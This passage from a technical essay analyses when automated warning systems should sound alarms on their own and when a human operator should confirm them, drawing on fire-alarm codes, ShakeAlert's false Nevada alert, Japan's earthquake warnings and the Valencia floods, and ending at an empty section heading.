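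Tiredness builds up over a whole shift. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person who improves during a short warm-up and then gets worse as the decisions add up. The people it models are simulated, and only the cases they receive tire them. Operators at the station would receive hardly any cases but could still be tired after six hours of watching screens on which nothing happens.

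### Counting the same evidence twice

An operator's approval is worth most when it is based on information the machine hasn't used. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from only one of them means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient independently, the chance is 83.1%. But if both have read the same X-ray in the same way, the second flag leaves the chance close to 6.5%.

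People often overlook this, a mistake that economists call correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues model a person who makes it while estimating an unknown quantity. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The model describes the quality of evidence by its precision, which is higher when the evidence is more accurate. If τ is the precision of the AI's evidence, and T is the total precision of the AI's evidence, the person's evidence and what everybody knew beforehand, the average squared error of the person using the AI is:

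error = 1 ÷ T + 2 × λ × τ ÷ T²

The last term is the penalty for overlap. Suppose two-thirds of the AI's evidence is already familiar, and the person's evidence and the earlier knowledge each have a precision of 1. The formula then gives these errors:

| Precision of the AI | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.667 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.500 |
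| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.456 | 0.417 |

A weak AI makes the person's decisions slightly worse, an AI as good as the person improves them, and a strong AI does better alone. If the overlap is less than half, even a weak AI helps. If it is more than three-quarters, in this example, the person and the AI together never do better than the better of the two alone. Someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse with the AI's evidence than without it. The argument for leaving the person out therefore depends on the person continuing to misjudge the overlap, which training or a better screen might correct.

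In a follow-up, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) cover yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to sound an alarm. They add a trust factor, β, by which the person multiplies the AI's evidence, so a β of 1 means taking it at face value. For someone who ignores the overlap, a more capable AI can reduce accuracy once the overlap exceeds 1 − β/2. This threshold is one half for a person who trusts the AI fully and rises as trust falls, so some distrust gives protection.

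The estimate of trust comes from records of 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, although GPT-4o alone would have done better than the people using it. People gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. With trust that low, the person's evidence and the AI's would have to overlap by more than about 86% before a better AI could do harm. The records are good evidence that people undervalued the AI, but weak evidence that they counted anything twice, because the overlap was too small to establish whether people noticed it.

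At the station, an operator who approves the alarm after looking at the smoke reading again has checked very little. A camera picture that the system hasn't analysed or a call from somebody on the platform is more useful. The operator's approval would raise the probability of fire from 16% to about 78% if it were independent, but would leave it at 16% if the operator only repeated the machine's judgement.

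### Break-even false-alarm rates for robots

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, did a similar sum for monitors that watch a robot arm and raise an alarm when it seems to be failing. The robot then stops, resets and starts the task again. They calculated a break-even false-alarm rate, the highest rate at which acting on the alarms is still better than ignoring them:

break-even rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × share of failures caught × saving per catch ÷ cost per false alarm

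In one set of simulated tasks, the robot failed in about 14% of its attempts. One monitor raised an alarm when the robot's hand had not moved far for some time. It caught 88% of the failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220, so each catch saved time worth only about 0.09 of a reset. Each false alarm interrupted an attempt that would have succeeded, which wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets. The monitor would therefore have broken even at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, but its actual rate was 7.25%. With a different program controlling the robot, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%. Even a detector that recognized every failure at the first step would have broken even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%.

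The usual measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but the cost calculation did not favour them over never intervening in any of 15. The researchers set another monitor to give 5% false alarms, but it gave 26.5% on new tasks.

These percentages don't transfer to fire alarms, because in a station a miss is far worse than a false alarm. Every failure in the simulations was a robot running out of time, so a miss wasted a few seconds and a false alarm wasted more time than an alarm could save. If a false alarm in the station counts as 1 unit of harm, the same kind of calculation shows that an automatic alarm is better than waiting for confirmation as long as false warnings come on fewer than about 20% of days. If it counts as 50 units, the limit is about 0.4%, which the station's system narrowly exceeds at 0.5%. A buyer could write such a limit into the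 contract, provided the supplier had to meet it in the station and not only in the laboratory.

### Figures that nobody knows well

The least certain input is usually the base rate, p. Ten years without a serious fire at a station don't prove that p is zero. By a common statistical rule of thumb, it could still be as high as 3 in 3,650 days, and it could be far lower. This uncertainty matters because the break-even harm from a false alarm falls almost in proportion to p, from about 39 units at one emergency in 1,000 days to about 4 at one in 10,000.

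The practical approach is to repeat the calculation over the whole plausible range. If a false alarm does 2 units of harm, the automatic alarm is better at both of those rates, and if it does 50, confirmation is better at both. Between 4 and 39 units, the choice depends on the actual rate, which the station doesn't know, and a more precise calculation won't settle it.

A missed fire can kill people, and people disagree about whether to put a monetary value on deaths. The station can avoid some of this disagreement by comparing the number of deaths caused by false alarms and by misses. If a needless evacuation kills somebody one time in 2,000 and a missed fire kills five people on average, a miss is 10,000 times as bad. This comparison leaves out injuries and fear. It also treats a death on the stairs during a false alarm as equal to a death in a fire without an alarm, which a bereaved family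 or a court may not accept.

Another difficulty is that P has to be calibrated, meaning that fire is present in 20% of the cases where the system gives a probability of 20%. Many learned models give scores between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities but aren't calibrated. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) tested two public models that detect fire and smoke in pictures. At the same threshold of 0.5, one missed 17.3% of the pictures that contained fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%.

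Sandireddy's remedy doesn't need true probabilities. The designer collects pictures that contain fire or smoke, sorts them by score and sets the threshold so that only the chosen share, say 5%, falls below it. For a 5% target, the thresholds were about 0.28 for one model and 0.42 for the other, and the models raised false alarms on 1.2% to 3.0% of harmless pictures. For a 1% target, the false alarm rate rose to between 6.7% and 21.9%, partly because the models had detected nothing in some of the pictures with fire or smoke.

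Those rates are per picture. A camera that took one picture a minute would take 1,440 a day, so a 1.2% rate would mean about 17 false alarms a day, though they would probably come in clusters because consecutive pictures are much alike. The method also controls only the average, and with the 5% target, both models still missed more than 8% of the pictures that showed smoke but no flames, as many fires do at first. The threshold may stop working when the cameras, the scene or the weather change.

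Rare disasters make this calculation less reliable. Suppose that once in 1,000 years the station has a fire that would cost a million units if missed. With the system's 2% miss rate, this adds about 0.055 units a day to the cost of the automatic alarm, more than twice everything else in the sum. If such a fire comes once in 10,000 years, it adds about 0.005. No station has records that could show which frequency is right. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value, and one possibility is to set a minimum standard that the system must meet even on its worst days.

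Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, show how far the two approaches can differ. They model an organization whose staff and automatic checker look for errors together, and which trains staff only as far as training lowers its expected cost. With the best checker in the model, the organization detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but it stops training its staff, who catch 21.5% when the checker first fails. With a worse checker, the staff stay in practice and catch 75% when it first fails.

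The better the checker, the less extra staff skill reduces errors while the checker works. The lowest-cost plan therefore maintains less skill, which leaves the organization badly prepared for a failure. In the model, requiring staff to always be able to catch at least half of the errors raises the cost by about 15% with the best checker. Staff can also catch more errors while the checker is down by accepting more false alarms. When the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 20%, detection rises from 21.5% to 50.6%. A station whose detectors are out of order would therefore tell the operator to sound the alarm on weaker evidence than usual until the detectors work again.

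## Checking whether a person has time to decide

Confirmation is only worth considering if the operator can answer before people get hurt. A time budget checks this by starting with the time until harm and subtracting everything else that has to fit into it:

time left for a decision = time until harm − detection time − delivery time − protection time

Delivery time is how long an alarm takes to reach people after the decision to sound it. Protection time is how long they then need to get out of danger.

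Suppose a fire makes platform 2 untenable after 240 seconds, meaning that people can no longer see or breathe well enough to escape. The system takes 20 seconds to detect the smoke, the announcement takes 10 seconds, and the 600 passengers take 120 seconds to clear the platform. That leaves the operator 240 − 20 − 10 − 120 = 90 seconds to decide.

The operator's check takes too long, because the time budget has to cover slow responses as well as typical ones. In drills, the operator's median response is 40 seconds, which leaves 50 seconds to spare, but one response in 20 takes 150 seconds or more, perhaps because the operator is on the phone or can't find the right camera. In those cases, passengers hear the alarm at least 180 seconds after the fire starts. If they leave at a steady five a second, about 300 are still on the platform when it becomes untenable.

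The earlier calculation counted every delayed alarm as 100 units of harm. That figure averages many checks that do almost no harm, because everybody still gets out, and a few that may do nearly as much harm as a missed alarm.

The station's records should have a separate column for lateness. If they show only "approved", a 150-second response to a real fire would be counted as a success. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (2026), which covers an earthquake in Turkey, separates alerts that came before the shaking from those that came after it. Its success rate is the number of alerts that came in time divided by the number that should have, so a late alert lowers the rate as much as a missed one.

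The other figures in the budget vary too. If a faster fire made the platform untenable in 180 seconds, the operator would have only 30 seconds. The worst figures for every stage would seldom occur together by chance, so adding them up may be too pessimistic. But they can share a cause, as when thick smoke slows the passengers and brings the operator more phone calls. Timing whole exercises, from detection to an empty platform, would capture such links better than measuring each stage separately.

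Designers can also gain time, for example by opening the exit gates as soon as a detector trips. Clearing the platform might then take 100 seconds instead of 120, which would leave 110 seconds for the decision, still too few for a 150-second response.

### Earthquake warnings

Earthquake early warning is the clearest case in which there is no time for a human check. ShakeAlert, which the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington, detects an earthquake that has already begun and is meant to warn people before the strong shaking reaches them. This is possible because an earthquake's P-waves arrive before its slower, more destructive S-waves. P-waves travel at about 3.7 miles a second and usually do little damage, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026).

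McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues (2025), in *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes*, describe how a warning gets from the ground to a phone:

1. About 1,400 seismic stations send their readings to four processing centres.
2. Once at least four stations have picked up P-waves, a program estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude. Where stations are close together, the first alert is usually ready 4 to 6 seconds after the earthquake begins.
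3. Other programs update the estimate as the fault continues to break, using satellite positioning for the largest earthquakes. The software then calculates how strong the shaking will be in each area.
4. If the magnitude and expected shaking are high enough, the software publishes a message.
5. Partner organizations pass it on to phones under their own rules. The MyShake app alerts people at magnitude 4.5 or more, wherever the software expects at least weak shaking. Wireless Emergency Alerts, the US government's system for messages to phones, requires magnitude 5.0 and light shaking.

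Many phones connected to the internet receive the message within a second. MyShake has taken 2 to 5 seconds to deliver it, and Wireless Emergency Alerts took between 4 seconds and tens of seconds in a 2019 test. People then need 5 to 15 seconds to drop to the floor, get under cover and hold on.

The table is based on an assumed S-wave speed of 3.5 km a second, and on 5 seconds for detection, 3 for delivery and 10 for taking cover.

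| Distance from the epicentre | Strong shaking arrives after | Time left for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km | 9 s | −9 s |
| 60 km | 17 s | −1 s |
| 100 km | 29 s | 11 s |
| 150 km | 43 s | 25 s |

A negative figure means that even an instant decision comes too late for some people to take cover. McGuire and colleagues call the area nearest the epicentre, where no useful warning is possible, the late-alert zone. At 150 km, there seems to be time for a person to make a quick check, but inspecting readings from several stations would probably use up all of it. The shaking is also usually weaker that far away.

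ShakeAlert's designers instead let the software use some of this time to collect more data. For the first 5 seconds after the first alert, the system warns only people within 100 km. When an earthquake struck Prattville, California, in May 2023, the software first estimated its magnitude at 6.4, then lowered the estimate to 5.5 within 5 seconds. The delay prevented an unnecessary emergency alert in Sacramento.

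A short wait can greatly improve an estimate. When an earthquake struck the Chinese city of Yibin in August 2026, a disaster-reduction laboratory in Chengdu sent out an automatic alert for magnitude 7.7 five seconds after the earthquake began. According to Global Times' *False alarm* (2026), the estimate fell to 6.4 a second later and 3.7 a second after that, and the true magnitude was 4.7. Waiting two more seconds would have prevented the panic that followed, because the software could have collected more readings, though no person could have checked anything in that time.

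### The false alert of 4 December 2025

ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, at 8.07 a.m. on 4 December 2025, but no earthquake had occurred. Phones as far away as San Francisco received an instruction to drop, cover and hold on, and at least one television station reported the earthquake as real. According to *Trump administration's disaster strategy* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), millions of people got the warning.

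The automatic summary from ShakeAlert (2025) listed a warning time of about 12 seconds for Reno. MyShake takes 2 to 5 seconds to deliver an alert, so people there would have had 7 to 10 seconds to take cover, which is barely enough even without a human check.

The system had readings from five stations, one more than it needed. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (13 January 2026) explains what went wrong at each. Three gave false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres. The seismometer at the fourth malfunctioned. The fifth, in a built-up area, picked up local noise, which is common but rarely strong enough to matter. Because the first three shared a fault, they added much less evidence than three independent stations would have.

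ShakeAlert's software has safeguards meant to stop such signals from causing an alert, but USGS concedes that they were insufficient. In December, the director of Nevada's seismological laboratory had already blamed part of the problem on a faulty power system at one station (Graff, 2025, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*). Angie Lux, a ShakeAlert scientist at Berkeley, said that this station had caused problems with data transmission and that the system should have discarded the bad data. The January account doesn't mention the power fault, which could have caused the communications trouble.

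False readings had also affected the system a year earlier, during a real magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino. Lux, Saunders and colleagues (2026) explain in *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* that, by luck, one station's false reading helped keep the estimated location accurate. They list the handling of such readings among the problems the earthquake revealed. Their paper came out after the false alert, however, so it doesn't establish how much the system's engineers understood beforehand.

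People checked the December alert only after it had gone out. USGS scientists quickly removed it, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*, and the agency announced that the event "did not occur". But the automatic summary produced at 8.12 a.m. still listed the earthquake, and Berkeley's seismology team didn't post its explanation on social media until 9.55, according to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*. A correction that takes even one minute comes too late to affect whether people take cover.

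Five members of Congress then wrote to the director of USGS to ask why several stations had reported shaking, what safeguards existed, how USGS was working with local emergency officials, and what criteria determined whether an alert went out (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). In the January account, USGS answers the first question in some detail. On safeguards, it promises to change how the software recognizes false signals but doesn't describe the changes or give a date. It doesn't address its work with local officials or the criteria for alerts.

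Graff reports only one completed measure, the temporary disconnection of some Nevada stations. This made another false alert less likely, but it may have slowed the detection of a real earthquake there. Newsom linked the error to federal funding cuts, while the Department of the Interior called it "purely technical". Both could be true, since a cut in maintenance could cause a technical fault, but the January account contains no evidence either way.

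### How often ShakeAlert is right

*Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports 95 events that the system estimated at magnitude 4.5 or more from October 2019 to September 2023, of which 94 came from real earthquakes. The system gave no solution for four earthquakes of that size, all at the edge of its area, and located three others so poorly that the researchers counted them as missed.

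The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* reports 41 public alerts and 12 missed earthquakes for the same period. The system had underestimated the magnitude of five of the 12, so the two sources seem to differ mainly in what they count. Anyone comparing two suppliers' miss rates could have the same problem.

According to MyShake, the system had delivered more than 170 real alerts by December 2025, and a USGS official told KQED that this was the first completely false one. One error in about 171 alerts gives a predictive value of over 99%, compared with 16% for the station's fire warnings. Having a person check every alert would have delayed more than 170 real ones to prevent at most one false one.

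However, an alert for a real earthquake may not be useful to the person who receives it. In June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County triggered alerts to well over a million people, many of whom felt nothing. The low alert threshold gives people near the epicentre more time, but it also alerts people much farther away. According to the Congressional Research Service, Wireless Emergency Alerts often arrived after the shaking had started. The 99% figure includes both kinds of alert.

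### Japan's earthquake warnings

The Japan Meteorological Agency has sent automatic earthquake warnings to the public since 2007. It also sends earlier, less certain forecasts to users such as railways. The agency can issue a forecast using data from one station, but it has traditionally required data from at least two before warning the public.

On 1 August 2016, electrical noise at one station near Tokyo led Japan's earthquake warning software to forecast a magnitude 9.1 earthquake in Tokyo Bay. Some trains stopped and some phone apps passed the forecast on, but the general public warning did not go out. Stopping a train briefly for nothing usually does little harm, so it makes sense for railways to act on weaker evidence than the public warning requires.

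Requiring more stations does not prevent every false alarm. In January 2018, the Japanese software treated two small earthquakes in different parts of the country as one large one and warned the Tokyo region. Both earthquakes were real, so a rule about faulty stations would not have prevented the warning. ShakeAlert requires at least four stations, compared with Japan's two, but it still issued the Nevada alert. Requiring more stations also delays alerts, especially where stations are far apart, because the waves must reach each extra station.

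Japan's system has also failed to warn people. During the earthquake of 11 March 2011, the agency issued its first public warning about 8.6 seconds after a station detected the waves. But the early magnitude estimate was too low, and the warning did not cover Tokyo, which then shook strongly. Neither country has addressed this by having a person approve alerts, because that person would have to work from the same incomplete readings.

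### Valencia, October 2024

A flood usually allows far more time to decide than an earthquake does, but people may still act too late. On 29 October 2024, floods killed about 230 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. The national weather agency had issued a red warning, its highest level, at 7.36 a.m. The regional emergency committee met at 5 p.m., but the regional government's alert did not reach phones until 8.11 p.m., after many of the victims had died.

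Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, the judge investigating the deaths, found in orders issued in 2025 that the alert was late and wrong. It told people to avoid travelling but didn't tell those on ground floors or in underground garages to go upstairs. She concluded that the authorities could have prevented the deaths, though not the damage to property. These are findings from a criminal investigation, not a verdict.

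The regional government argued in its defence that the river authority had sent no message about the Poyo ravine, the source of much of the flooding, for about two and a half hours that afternoon. Ruiz Tobarra did not accept this explanation, because officials had other information, including emergency calls from towns that were already flooding. Even counting only from 6.43 p.m., when the river authority reported an enormous flow in the ravine, officials took 88 minutes to send the alert, while most people need a minute or two to climb to the next floor.

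The delay happened even though the time budget was large enough for a human decision. When there is plenty of time, nothing marks the last safe moment to act, and the people in charge may go on discussing the wording or waiting for better information. Officials can use the same time budget to find that moment by working backwards from the expected arrival of the water. If it will reach a town at 6.30, an alert takes 5 minutes to deliver and people need 30 minutes to get upstairs and help their neighbours, officials must decide by 5.55. Forecasts of when a flood will arrive can be wrong by an hour or more, so a cautious official would set an earlier deadline.

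An automatic alert linked to a gauge in the ravine might have gone out sooner. But the flood destroyed the gauge that evening, and the alert would still have needed to tell people in garages the right thing to do. The Valencia flood is stronger evidence for agreeing on deadlines and messages beforehand than for removing officials from the decision.

### Operator action in nuclear power stations

When engineers analyse a possible nuclear accident, they may "credit" an operator's action, meaning that they count on it to keep the reactor safe. Regulators restrict this in the first minutes to avoid relying on quick human decisions. Under British guidance, for example, a station's automatic protection should cope for about 30 minutes without human help, and German practice uses the same figure. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 instead sets minimum times that vary with the kind of event and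 action.

Operators may act before thirty minutes have passed, but the rule stops designers from assuming that they will. It also gives operators time to understand a situation in which dozens of alarms may sound at once. Thirty minutes is a cautious convention rather than a measured limit on human performance.

The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 shows why operators may need that time. The emergency cooling pumps started automatically about two minutes after the accident began. Within a few minutes, the operators cut the flow sharply because a misleading instrument reading made them think the reactor had too much water. The automatic start was correct, because the reactor was losing water, and part of its core later melted.

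A 30-minute rule would exclude the station's operator from the decision about any fast fire, since even the best response has to come within 90 seconds. Such a strict rule isn't justified there, because a needless evacuation can injure people, whereas shutting down a reactor unnecessarily costs a lot of money but usually leaves it in a safer state. The principle of relying on an operator's action only when nearly all operators could complete it in time applies better to the station than the 30-minute figure does.

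### Why a shortage of time isn't enough

A time budget too short for a person to confirm an alarm doesn't by itself justify letting the system sound it. Suppose the station's crowd monitor predicts that a crush will begin on the stairs in 15 seconds. No operator could reliably check that prediction in time, but a siren could make the crowd push harder and cause the crush.

If a needless alarm in a packed crowd does half as much harm as a missed crush, the earlier threshold rule allows an alarm only when the probability of danger is above one third. The lack of time doesn't lower that figure. If only one in ten of the monitor's warnings is right, the station would do better to stop more people from entering the stairs, which does little harm if the warning is wrong.

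There is a good case for letting ShakeAlert act alone because its alerts are usually right and the action it recommends is mild. A person who crouches under a table because of a false alert loses a few seconds and perhaps some sleep. McGuire and colleagues note that some countries' systems recommend evacuation while others discourage it. If the December message had told people to run outside, the same false readings could have caused many more injuries, with no change in the time available.

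The shortage of time can also result from earlier choices. The station's operator has 90 seconds partly because the platform takes 120 seconds to clear, and a wider emergency staircase might leave enough time for a check. A supplier selling automatic operation has a reason to quote the fastest plausible fire, while a manager who wants to keep the operator in charge has a reason to quote the median response. The station should therefore ask for the evidence behind every figure in the time budget before it concludes that a fire leaves too little time for a check.

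The budget also does not determine who is responsible for a mistake. No individual decided to send the Nevada alert, but people had chosen the conditions for sending it. USGS set the minimum thresholds with the three states' emergency agencies, and its partners chose their own thresholds within those limits. The members of Congress could therefore address their questions to the director of USGS, although nobody there had approved the alert.

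## Choosing between advice, confirmation, veto and automatic alarm

A time budget can show that an operator has enough time to decide, but the operator may be on the phone or away from the desk when a warning comes. Designers therefore also have to choose what happens when nobody answers. The four main arrangements correspond to levels 4 to 7 of the ten-level scale. If the system only advises or asks for confirmation, no alarm sounds unless the operator acts. With a veto window, the alarm sounds after a fixed time unless the operator stops it. An automatic alarm sounds immediately, without waiting for the operator.

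### Advice only

At the station, an advice-only system would display the smoke reading, a camera picture and a recommendation. The operator would then decide whether to sound the alarm, which is controlled from a separate panel that the software can't operate. The main advantage of this separation is that a software fault can't set off the alarm and empty the station.

If the operator is absent, nobody sees the recommendation. An overloaded operator may read it late and then lose more time at the panel choosing the right zone and message. If the operator dismisses a real fire, nothing corrects the mistake.

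Advice alone suits actions that can wait and that depend on things the sensors don't measure. Giving the all-clear is the best example in the station table, since somebody has to walk round and look. Silencing an alarm also belongs here. So does a general alarm for crowding, because no second instrument can check the crowd monitor's output.

### Confirmation and the presignal feature

With confirmation, the software prepares the alarm and sounds it once the operator presses "approve". This is quicker than working a panel by hand, which helps most when the operator is overloaded, but it also makes careless approval easier. If the operator wrongly rejects the warning or is absent, the passengers get no alarm, however certain the system is.

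Confirmation is suitable when acting wrongly could do at least as much harm as acting late. Calling armed police is an example, since officers might confront an innocent person. Starting the smoke-extraction fans is less clear-cut. The fans can draw smoke across an escape route, so the operator should check the cameras first, unless engineers have already tested the fans for a fire in that part of the station.

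NFPA 72, the US National Fire Alarm and Signaling Code, has a similar arrangement called the presignal feature. The first signal sounds only in a place that always has staff, such as a control room. Rietz (2017), a fire-alarm designer, explains in *Purposefully Delayed Fire Alarm Notification* that the general alarm can then depend entirely on a person, with no time limit on the decision. The code also allows a version in which the equipment delays the general alarm by more than a minute. Rietz gives airports and large convention centres as places that might qualify, because they can respond quickly and an evacuation could itself harm many people.

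The U.S. Fire Administration's *Fire Alarms & Detection* (2012) warns that presignal systems may be undesirable because somebody has to intervene. The U.S. Life Safety Code allows them only in certain types of existing buildings, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *An overview of fire alarm notification strategies*.

### The veto window in the US fire code

NFPA 72 also contains a good model for a veto window, the positive alarm sequence. The National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the code, set out the steps in its committee's text for the 2022 edition (NFPA (2020) is the source of the timings here):

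1. An automatic detector trips, and the control panel signals this to the staff. The rest of the building hears nothing.
2. A qualified person has 15 seconds to acknowledge the signal at the panel. If nobody does, the full alarm sounds immediately.
3. Acknowledging the signal starts an investigation period of up to 180 seconds.
4. If the person finds no fire and resets the system in that time, the building stays quiet. If nobody resets it, the full alarm sounds.
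5. If a second detector responds during the investigation, the full alarm sounds at once, whatever the person has found so far.

The full alarm follows the building's evacuation plan, so it may cover only part of a large building. A manual alarm handle normally sets it off without delay. But since the 2022 edition, an official can approve a system in which the handles also start the sequence, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer.

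The local official who enforces the code has to approve the sequence before a building's owner can use it. *The time delay between sprinkler actuation and fire alarm notification* (Mahoney, 2022) adds that the building needs a detailed response plan. It also needs trained people on duty whenever the sequence is in use, which rules out many buildings. Rietz says they should know the building, the programmed sequence, and the different detectors and what activates them. They have to reach an accurate decision within three minutes, which Rietz calls "a lot to ask of a person". Consulting-Specifying Engineer cautions that the risk of the delay could outweigh its benefits in a building without other protection, such as sprinklers and fire-resistant walls.

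The current edition of NFPA 72 is from 2025. *Initiating Device and Notification Appliance Changes to the NFPA 72® 2025 Edition* (Rietz, 2025) gives 2028 as the date of the next. Two reviews, Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *What you need to know about the 2025 edition of NFPA 72* and Security Sales & Integration's *Fireside Chat* (2025), describe changes to the chapter that contains the positive alarm sequence but mention none to the sequence itself. California has adopted the 2025 edition with amendments, which are reproduced in Corada's *2025 California Standards for Accessible Design Guide*. The amendments still permit the sequence with official approval, except for smoke detectors in patients' rooms in some kinds of care building.

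If the operator is absent or too busy to acknowledge the signal, the sequence delays the alarm by only 15 seconds. If the operator acknowledges the signal and then gets distracted, the alarm sounds when the investigation period ends. The sequence gives much less protection against an operator who is wrong. An operator who mistakes a real fire for a hot brake and resets the system stops the alarm. The detector should trip again if the smoke is still there, but the operator then gets another three minutes and could repeat the mistake. The station could allow only one reset per incident, so that a second warning from the same platform within, say, ten minutes sounds the alarm immediately.

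### Fitting the window to the station

The American timings are too long for platform 2, because together they allow 195 seconds and the station's operator has only 90. If the operator acknowledged the warning and then did nothing, passengers would hear the alarm 225 seconds after the fire started, 15 seconds before the platform became untenable. At five people a second, only about 75 of the 600 would get out in time.

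Since 180 seconds is a maximum, the station can choose a shorter investigation time. With 15 seconds to acknowledge and 60 to investigate, passengers would hear the alarm within 105 seconds and clear the platform within 225 seconds. The operator's median response in drills is 40 seconds, so more than half of the decisions would still come before the time limit. Responses of 150 seconds or more would no longer delay an alarm, but some false warnings would set off the alarm before the operator could cancel it.

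The American rule about a second detector also needs adapting. The station's system warns the operator only when several readings agree, so under this rule nearly every warning would sound the alarm immediately, and the operator would rarely get to investigate. The station could instead sound the alarm immediately only if a detector of another type, or one in another part of the building, also responds. A similar detector beside the first adds little evidence of a fire, because smoke from one hot brake can trip both.

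With these changes, the veto window suits the platform 2 alarm and the general alarm if smoke is the reason for them. A needless evacuation does enough harm to justify a quick check, but leaving people beside a fire because nobody answered would be worse.

### The immediate automatic alarm

Most American fire alarms sound without waiting for an operator. By default, NFPA 72 requires the alarm to sound within 10 seconds of a detector's signal, and Rietz writes that the vast majority of systems work this way. An absent or overloaded operator therefore can't delay the alarm, and a mistaken one can do harm only by silencing it afterwards. But everybody also hears the false alarms. IBTimes UK's *Three London Underground stations evacuated because staff burnt toast* reports that toast in staff rooms set off the fire alarms at Victoria, Oxford Circus and Wood Lane on separate occasions. A member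 of staff could have found the cause in less than a minute.

"Immediate" can also be misleading, because the 10 seconds begin when the detector signals, not when the fire starts. Mahoney describes a video of a shop fire that puzzled many viewers because the sprinklers were running but no alarm was sounding. The code gives the switch that detects flowing water up to 90 seconds to respond, because a pressure surge in the pipes can look like a working sprinkler. The alarm can therefore sound 100 seconds after the water starts flowing, even if no person delays it. A time budget should count such delays as detection time.

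Some delays are worthwhile because they improve the machine's evidence without involving a person. With alarm verification, the panel resets a smoke detector that has tripped, waits up to a minute and sounds the alarm only if the smoke is still there. ShakeAlert's short wait for more readings serves the same purpose. But designers shouldn't just add one delay to another. A minute of verification followed by the full positive alarm sequence would take 255 seconds, and the station's platform becomes untenable after 240. Rietz reports that the code normally forbids such combinations with presignal systems, and Consulting-Specifying Engineer advises against them in general.

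Several actions in the station table should happen immediately. Warning the operator and paging staff cause little disruption, and every later step depends on them. The system can also unlock the exit gates and hold the next train outside the station while somebody checks, since staff can reverse both within a minute or two. It should sound the general alarm immediately only if the fire is spreading too fast for the shortened window or an independent detector has already confirmed it.

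### An operator who is absent 30% of the time

The station has one operator, who takes breaks, answers the phone and sometimes helps a passenger. Suppose that nobody answers 30% of warnings. The other figures are the same as before: the system detects 98% of emergencies and gives a false warning on 0.5% of ordinary days, and an operator who answers passes 90% of real warnings and 5% of false ones. The share of emergencies that get an alarm is then:

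confirmation = 0.98 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 62%

veto window = 0.98 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 91%

The extra 0.3 in the second line represents the unanswered warnings, which all become alarms. The same substitution gives the false alarms:

| Arrangement | Missed emergencies, operator always answers | Missed emergencies, 30% unanswered | False alarms per 1,000 days, 30% unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 12% | 38% | 0.2 |
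| Veto window | 12% | 9% | 1.7 |
| Automatic alarm | 2% | 2% | 5 |

Advice only would do no better than confirmation, and probably worse because of the extra work at the panel.

When the operator always answers, confirmation and the veto window miss exactly the same share of emergencies, because the operator sees the same evidence and makes the same mistakes with either one. They differ in the second column only because of what the system does when the operator doesn't answer. Confirmation misses 29 in 100 real emergencies for lack of an answer, whereas a system with a veto window sounds the alarm in those cases.

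The veto window misses fewer emergencies when the operator is sometimes away, because an operator who is present wrongly dismisses one real warning in ten, while an absent one dismisses none. But false alarms also become more frequent, rising from about one every 4,000 days to one every 600. If the operator never answered, the veto window would give the same results as the automatic alarm, 15 seconds later.

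Moving from confirmation to a veto window adds about 5 false alarms for each missed emergency it prevents. Moving from a veto window to an automatic alarm adds about 48 for each additional missed emergency it prevents. If delay is ignored, the veto window is the best of the three when a miss is between about 5 and 48 times as bad as a false alarm. With the earlier penalties of 1,000 units for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, the ratio is 20, and the veto window remains the best even after adding 100 units for each real emergency that waits for a check. With those penalties, confirmation would be better than an automatic alarm if the operator always answered, but it is worse if the operator misses 30% of warnings.

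The 30% figure is invented, and a real station would have to measure its own, preferably by sending test warnings at random times. The calculation also assumes that the operator is equally likely to be unavailable whether or not there is a fire. In a real fire, the operator may be more likely to be on the phone, because passengers and staff are calling about the smoke. Confirmation would then miss more than 38% of emergencies, while a system with a veto window would still sound the alarm when the operator didn't respond. The calculation also leaves out the second-detector rule, which would add some true alarms and some false ones.

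### Alarms in stages

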